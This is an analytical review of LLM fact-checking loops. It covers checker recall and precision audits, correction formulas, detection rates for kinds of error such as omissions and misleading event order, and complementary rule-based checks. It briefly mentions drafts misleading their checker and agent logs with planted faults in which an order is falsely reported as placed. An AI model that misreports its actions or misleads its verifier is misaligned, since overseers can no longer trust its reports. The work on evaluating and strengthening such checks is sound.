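The paper's main result is that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. This figure includes only errors in claims that were still flagged at the end, so it excludes any errors in answers that converged, which have no flags.

The estimated 452 approved errors are about one for every four answers. Most of them probably survived, because the rewriter was told to fix the flagged claims and keep everything else. If no answer had more than one, about 24% of the answers would contain an approved error. The true share would be lower if some answers had several, but the 1.7% figure is still likely to be far too low.

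Masimov and colleagues also report that the system reduced hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude". They compare 284 wrong claims before correction with 32 faulty answers after it, but one answer can contain several wrong claims. The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, a reduction of 83%. This is still large, but it covers only errors that the checker detected.

To estimate the effect on all errors, an auditor can add the 452 approved errors to both totals:

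| | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors only | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| With the estimated approved errors | 736 | 501 | 32% |

The ends of the confidence interval give an overall reduction of between 19% and 62%. The calculation assumes that the errors the checker approved stayed in the text. A second pass rechecks the whole answer and may have removed some of them, but only about a quarter of the answers had one. The calculation may also overstate the reduction, because the total after correction omits any new errors that the rewriter introduced and the checker approved. A cut of about a third is therefore a rough estimate, but it describes the system more fairly than a tenfold cut does.

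### An earlier audit in oncology

The closest earlier study is *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026). Its system also splits medical answers into claims and allows up to three rounds of correction. Unlike in the cardiology system, the writer receives relevant guideline passages before answering. The checker can also use the question to confirm details about the patient.

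Its audit covered 215 questions and 1,825 claims. People judged every verdict, including approvals, so the recall figures account for errors the system missed.

| Questions | Recall | Precision | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, also used to refine the prompts | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real hospital cancer cases | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
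| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

On the three sets not used to refine the prompts, the checker caught about half of the wrong claims, not far from the 39% estimated for the cardiology system. Its precision was much higher than the cardiology system's, but the writer, checker, sources and questions all differed, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference.

The quality of the human review also varied. One medically trained scientist judged the first set and the hospital cases under supervision. Four doctors independently judged the second set, and a fifth settled ties. All four agreed in 85% of cases, yet their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.16, because nearly all the verdicts they reviewed were correct and the doctors would often have agreed by chance. Either figure alone would be misleading, so an audit should report both.

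The oncology study measured correction harm, although Masimov and colleagues describe it as a sampled audit that didn't. The preprint they cite, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (2025), reports that correction made 8%, 2% and 6% of answers worse on its three question sets. The journal version reports that, in the hospital cases, rewriting made 17% of the wrongly flagged claims false. This is close to the 20% in the cardiology study, although there were few such claims. The cardiology audit's main contribution is to trace individual errors to the corrections that caused them.

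### Using the measured error rates on new drafts

After an audit, a builder can use the results to correct the checker's raw figures on later drafts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Here θ is the true share of correct claims and *p* is the share of claims that the checker approves. The audit gives *q*₀, the share of wrong claims that the checker catches (its recall), and *q*₁, the share of correct claims that it approves.

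For the cardiology checker, *q*₀ is about 0.39 and *q*₁ about 0.977. If it approves 94% of the claims in a new batch and flags 6%, the formula gives θ = 0.90, so about 10% of the claims are wrong. In the original study, the checker flagged 4% of claims and about 5% were wrong. A rise of two percentage points in the flag rate would mean that errors had roughly doubled, provided the checker's error rates had stayed the same.

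This estimate is uncertain because recall is uncertain. About 5% of the batch's claims would be wrong if recall were 75%, and about 18% if it were 23%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. In one of their examples, a judge catches 70% of wrong answers, approves 90% of correct ones and approves 30% of the batch overall. About 200 human-labelled answers, half correct and half wrong, are enough to narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points.

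Finding 100 missed errors is the expensive part, because if 3.2% of approved claims are wrong, a person would have to read more than 3,000 of them. The model calls for the entire cardiology project cost $51.82, not counting anyone's time.

Labelling only the approved claims is not enough either. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the documents left out can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the selected ones as well. For a loop, that means labelling both flagged and approved claims. A builder with a limited budget can review a larger share of the claims on which two checkers disagree, as long as the final estimate is weighted to correct for the uneven sampling.

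## Which errors are caught and which get through

In most of the medical audits, the checker caught about 40% to 50% of the wrong claims, but the rate varied widely by kind of error. A claim-by-claim check works best when the draft plainly disagrees with the source, and it misses text that misleads even though every statement in it is true.

To see the range, suppose the note on the Harnell footbridge has one more sentence, about rust:

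| Kind of error | Source | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mismatch | It is a steel bridge, 84 metres long. | The steel bridge is 48 metres long. |
| Near match | An engineer said that rust may have weakened the deck. | Rust weakened the deck. |
| Hidden error | It closed for repairs in 2009 and reopened in 2011. | The bridge opened in 1987 and closed for repairs in 2009. |

In a *plain mismatch*, the draft gives a name, date or value that differs from the source, or adds a detail that isn't in the source. A *near match* has the right subject but changes a threshold, scope or unit, or makes a hedge stronger or weaker. In a *hidden error*, every claim in the draft is well supported, but the draft still misleads the reader. Both claims in the last row are true, yet a reader would think that the bridge is still closed.

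### Plain mismatches

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted known faults in logs to measure how well language models detect them. The logs came from AI agents that looked up test results and placed orders in a simulated hospital database. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct logs, each copy with one fault. Six open-weight models then judged every log and were shown the database's responses.

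| Planted fault | Average catch rate of the six models | Catch rate of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Unit changed, number kept | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% |
| Order reported as placed but never placed | 80% | 90% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 78% | 85% |
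| Value misreported | 49% | 35% |

The models also flagged about 6% of the correct logs. Most of these faults are gross, and the models found nearly all of them.

The last row is surprising because a misreported value ought to be the easiest error to check against a source. Part of the explanation is the question the models were asked. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that had passed a faulty log. In nine of them, the model's explanation mentioned that the value contradicted the record, but the model judged that this didn't make the log unsafe. Checking only whether a claim agrees with the source leaves less room for that judgment, though Ghafouri didn't test this. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the models also improved detection of these faults by 18 percentage points, which fits the earlier evidence that a draft can mislead its checker. Voting made detection worse, because a majority vote misses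 any error that most of the models miss.

Wrong numbers are among the easier errors to catch in long texts too. *LongNovel* (2026) tests models on 600 summaries of novels and book chapters, half of them faulty, with sources of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. A model gets credit only if it identifies the same mistake as the answer key. GPT-5.2-chat found 83% of the wrong numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 79% of the wrongly described events.

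Ivanov and colleagues report F1 scores for detecting each type of error in answers based on a tool's output. Without worked examples, Kimi 2.6 scored 71 on unsupported additions and 56 on contradictions when it judged whole answers. The lower score doesn't prove that contradictions are harder to catch, because F1 also falls when an error is rare, and the test set held about half as many contradictions as additions. A small model that Ivanov and colleagues trained on similar examples scored 96 on additions and 93 on contradictions, so a builder with labelled data can do much better by training a model than by giving a general one instructions.

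Invented references need a separate test. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with access to web search sorted 100 references into valid and invalid. Half were invalid, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy, but the models averaged 38%. The only model above 50% caught all the invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. Looking up the title and authors in a library catalogue is a safer first step than asking a model.

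A loop's settings can also make it miss obvious mismatches between the draft and the source facts. Xie and Ni's news system left most of its planted errors uncorrected for this reason.

### Near matches

*SemanticCite* (2025) gives a typical example. The source reports that regular exercise reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by up to 50% in some studies, and that results vary. The draft claims that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction. The subject and the number match, so a checker based on resemblance will approve the claim.

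No study seems to have measured separate detection rates for a slightly shifted threshold, a wider scope or a dropped hedge. The 99% detection rate for changed units in Ghafouri's experiment is a poor guide to them, because a potassium order in milligrams instead of milliequivalents looks wrong by itself, whereas a threshold of 175 looks as normal as one of 170. In the cardiology audit, the five approved claims that turned out to be wrong were all near matches.

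Research on citations comes closest to measuring which errors get through. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether leading models notice when a legal source discusses the right topic but makes a different point. The models accepted such citations 40% to 63% of the time. They also tended to accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

A checker is more useful if its verdict distinguishes these failures. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), a competition on checking citations in research papers, labels claims that overstate their source separately from claims whose source is only on the same topic. The rewriter can tone down an overstated claim, but a claim whose source is only on the same topic needs better evidence or deletion.

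Asking the writer for exact quotations doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each claim had to come with a word-for-word quotation. A program confirmed that the quotations were real, and a model judged whether they supported every detail of the claim. The last column adds claims for which a new search of the same guideline sections found a quotation that did:

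| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims their quotations fully support | After a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A program that checked only whether the quotation appeared in the source would have passed almost all of Opus 5's claims. A strict checker given only the quotation would have flagged more than 60% of them, but most of those flags would have been false alarms, because the guideline did support the claims. A loop should therefore search the source again before it rewrites a claim whose quotation doesn't fully support it.

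### Omissions

Omissions are common, and they leave no claim to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Omissions were also the most common fault (33%) among 2,155 faulty answers that Ivanov and colleagues collected from small models.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes from medical consultations. One note in each pair was correct, and the other had a single planted error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or changed one. They then tested eight designs of AI judge, which read the transcript and scored each note. They measured how often each design scored the faulty note lower than the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The rates were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or changed content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

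Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable for omissions. Reversing the direction of the check helped. The model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note:

| Version of the reversed check | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model calls for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
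| One long prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note, but only the version with separate calls named the missing fact every time, and a rewriter needs that information. Omissions of important facts were easier to catch. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, reports that the single prompt caught 58.9% of omissions graded critical.

Both versions failed to catch an omission when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section but mentioned in the diagnosis. This is arguably a smaller error, since a careful reader can still find the fact.

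*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a different task, reviewing lists of acceptable answers. Models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check the entries on a list but has to think of a missing one unprompted. Some of the detections reflected only the models' tendency to flag lists, including correct ones. Detection exceeded the rate of flags on correct lists by 30 points for wrong entries and 9 points for missing ones, and the 9 points could be chance.

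Omissions aren't always this hard to find. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), GPT-5 was good at noticing when a summary had skipped part of a conversation, after seeing worked examples of that error. Ivanov and colleagues' small model reached an F1 of 93 on omissions, although they call its performance weak in their discussion. That score probably won't carry over to long documents, because a tool's output is often a short list of fields and the test omissions came from the same procedures as the training ones. Human reviewers seem to have less trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

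#### Testing whether a draft depends on a fact

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions without asking a model for a verdict. They change one fact in the source, for instance "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds", and measure how much less likely the unchanged summary becomes:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X').$$

Here *S* is the summary, *X* the original source, *X*′ the altered source, and ℓ the average log-probability a language model gives each token of the summary. If the summary mentions the three quarters, altering the source should make the summary noticeably less likely. If the summary leaves the figure out, Δ should be close to zero.

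On 80 pairs of summaries, averaging over several alterations gave an *AUROC* of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen faulty text as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also changed the probabilities. After the researchers subtracted that effect from a simpler version with one alteration per fact, its AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62. The method also needs someone to choose which facts to test.

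*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) addresses that choice. The system learns which sentences in a patient's records usually matter from older summaries written by clinicians, then lists the important ones that a new summary doesn't cover. It takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. It was better than a prompted model at predicting which sentences clinicians would include, but finding an omission also requires checking whether the new summary covers those sentences.

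None of these checks can find a fact in a document the system never retrieved. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) warns that such gaps in clinical tools are likely to go unnoticed, and its authors know of no large study of their effects. A source-to-draft check should therefore run on the full source wherever possible, not only on the passages the writer saw.

### True claims that mislead

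Splitting a draft into separate claims loses the order in which the draft presents them. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built around this weakness. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A misleading version keeps each event true but puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

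The test uses 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent story in the new order. Zheng and colleagues then measured how well different methods could tell the true summaries from the misleading ones:

| Method | AUROC (50 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| FActScore's claim-by-claim method | 50.5 |
| Best of the other methods that check small units | 56.6 |
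| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, which also checks the order | 65.3 |

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptions that don't depend on order, checks both against the source, and compares the sequence of the correct events in the two texts:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D.$$

*S*<sub>E</sub> and *S*<sub>D</sub> are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and α is the share of all facts that are events. *S*<sub>EO</sub> is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a draft implies that the footbridge opened, reopened and then closed, one of the three pairs is reversed and *S*<sub>EO</sub> is 0.67, even though a claim-by-claim check would find nothing wrong.

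The order check clearly improves on checking claims alone, but it is only one point better than having the same model read the whole text. It was slightly worse on the subtlest distortions. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, though the evidence so far is mixed. In *LongNovel*, GPT-5.2-chat found only 36% of errors in time order, compared with 83% of wrong numbers. False causes were also among the hardest errors for the models tested. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well at spotting a wrong sequence in summaries of conversations.

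A false cause is easier to catch when it is explicit in the draft and the splitter keeps cause and effect in one claim. If the draft has only "A flood hit Harnell in 2009. The bridge closed that year", both claims pass and the reader infers that the flood closed the bridge.

A draft can also draw a faulty inference across sources. If one document reports a flood and another reports a bridge's closure, a draft that says the flood caused the closure makes a claim that neither document states. A strict checker that sees both documents can flag the claim, but a checker that compares each half with its own document may approve it. There seems to be no separate detection rate for this error or for misleading emphasis, such as a history of the bridge that spends four out of five sentences on its closure.

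### Errors in the source

A loop treats its source as correct, so it can't catch errors in the source unless the checker departs from its instructions and uses its own knowledge. Such errors can be common even in professional documents. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A loop that used these notes as source facts would carry the errors into its drafts.

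Outdated sources are easier to study, because publishers often record when one document replaces another. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Each test answer cited the old standard for a date when it no longer applied. Four models judged the answers, given the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents.

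With a correct record of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the entries, so that the record listed 24 of the old standards as still in force:

| Model | Caught from the two texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record added (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
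| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The record made every model worse at a task it could partly do without help. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't fix this. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma again caught most of the errors the record had made it miss. The warning also brought back false alarms on older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

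Looking up a source's status and comparing the source with any newer document on the subject are probably better kept as separate checks. A program can do the lookup, and a model that hasn't seen its result can do the comparison. Many loops hold only the old document, so nothing in their source facts shows that it is out of date.

### Random and persistent misses

Another check helps only if the checker might give a different verdict next time. Suppose a share *v* of errors is within the checker's reach, and it misses each of those with probability *m*, independently on every check. It never catches the rest. After *k* checks of the same draft, the share of errors caught at least once is

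$$R_k = v(1 - m^k).$$

With *v* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.2, one check catches 48% of errors, two catch 58% and three catch just under 60%, and more checks cannot raise the share above 60%.

A builder can estimate both values by planting known errors in some drafts and checking each draft twice without rewriting it. Dividing *R*₂ by *R*₁ gives 1 + *m*, so

$$m = \frac{R_2}{R_1} - 1, \qquad v = \frac{R_1}{1-m}.$$

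Suppose the first check catches 48 of 100 planted errors and the first two together catch 58. Then *v*, the share of errors the checker can catch, is about 0.61, and *m*, its chance of missing one of those in a single check, is about 0.21. The checker can't catch the other 39 or so, however many times it runs. Real errors don't divide neatly into these two groups, since a checker may catch some of them one time in twenty, but the estimate shows whether a third check is worth running. It should be made separately for each type of error.

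Ghafouri's results suggest that models would miss many of the same faults again on a second check. On average, the models missed 16% of the planted faults. If every fault had carried the same 16% risk on every check, two checks of a faulty log would have agreed 73% of the time. In a sample of repeated checks, the verdicts agreed 93.4% of the time. The comparison is rough because the sample also included correct logs and tests with less evidence. Combining all six models also helped little, because their errors largely overlapped. The gap between the percentage of faulty logs flagged and the percentage of correct logs flagged rose from 81 points for the best single model to about 85.

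*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly divides the writer's errors into those that disappear when the user rewords the question and those that survive every rewording. The lasting errors were the hardest to correct, even with outside knowledge, and were also hard for detection methods to catch. About ten rewordings were enough to sort the errors reliably. A builder could reword the checker's question in the same way to see which misses persist.

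Omissions persist however often the loop runs, because a model can't find a missing fact by checking a claim that doesn't mention it. Catching them requires a different check.

### Checks to add

Fixed rules and model judgements can each catch errors that the other misses. Ghafouri's rule-based program caught every skipped laboratory check and every order that the agent falsely reported as placed. But it caught only 30% of the changed units and none of the wrong codes, which the models found easily. The program alone caught 71% of all faults, a majority of the models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The correct logs had to pass the same program to enter the study, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the program would raise false alarms on other correct logs.

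Hobbs and Hinson found that false alarms are the main danger with rules about numbers. The system in *ScientistOne* (2026) reduces that danger by having the writer tag each numerical claim with the evidence behind it, such as a line in an experiment's log. A program then compares the number with that line and the lines near it, allowing a small tolerance and converting percentages to fractions and milliseconds to seconds. This is much safer than searching the whole source for the number.

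The table lists a suitable extra check for each type of error. Most of these pairings are untested in a full loop, so a builder should measure how often the checks raise false alarms before letting them trigger rewrites.

| Error | Does a claim-by-claim check find it? | Evidence | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, date or value | Usually | 93–98% of wrong patients, codes and tenfold doses, but 49% of misreported values (Ghafouri) | Exact comparison with the cited line, after converting units |
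| Invented detail | Often, if the loop flags unverifiable claims | F1 of 68–71 for general models (Ivanov and colleagues) | A required source passage for every claim |
| Invented reference | Unreliably | 38% accuracy (*GhostCite*) | Catalogue lookup |
| Shifted threshold, scope or hedge | Sometimes | No separate rate | Comparison of numbers, conditions and words such as "may" with the source sentence |
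| Real citation that doesn't support the claim | Sometimes | Models accepted 40–63% (*Is this Citation on Point?*) | A quotation that covers every part of the claim |
| Omission | No | 0.50–0.63, where 0.5 is guessing (Fox and colleagues) | A list of the source's important facts, each looked up in the draft |
| Misleading order or implied cause | Rarely | AUROC of 50.5 for FActScore's method (Zheng and colleagues) | Comparison of event order, and a reading of the whole draft |
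| Misleading emphasis | No | Not measured | A person who reads the draft beside the source |
| Faulty inference across sources | Only if the draft states the conclusion | No separate rate | A check of the conclusion against all the sources together |
| Outdated source | Only with a newer document or a status record | 0 to 9 of 24 with an incomplete record (Shah and colleagues) | Status lookup, and a separate comparison with newer documents |
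| Mistake in the source | No | Not measured | A second, independent source |
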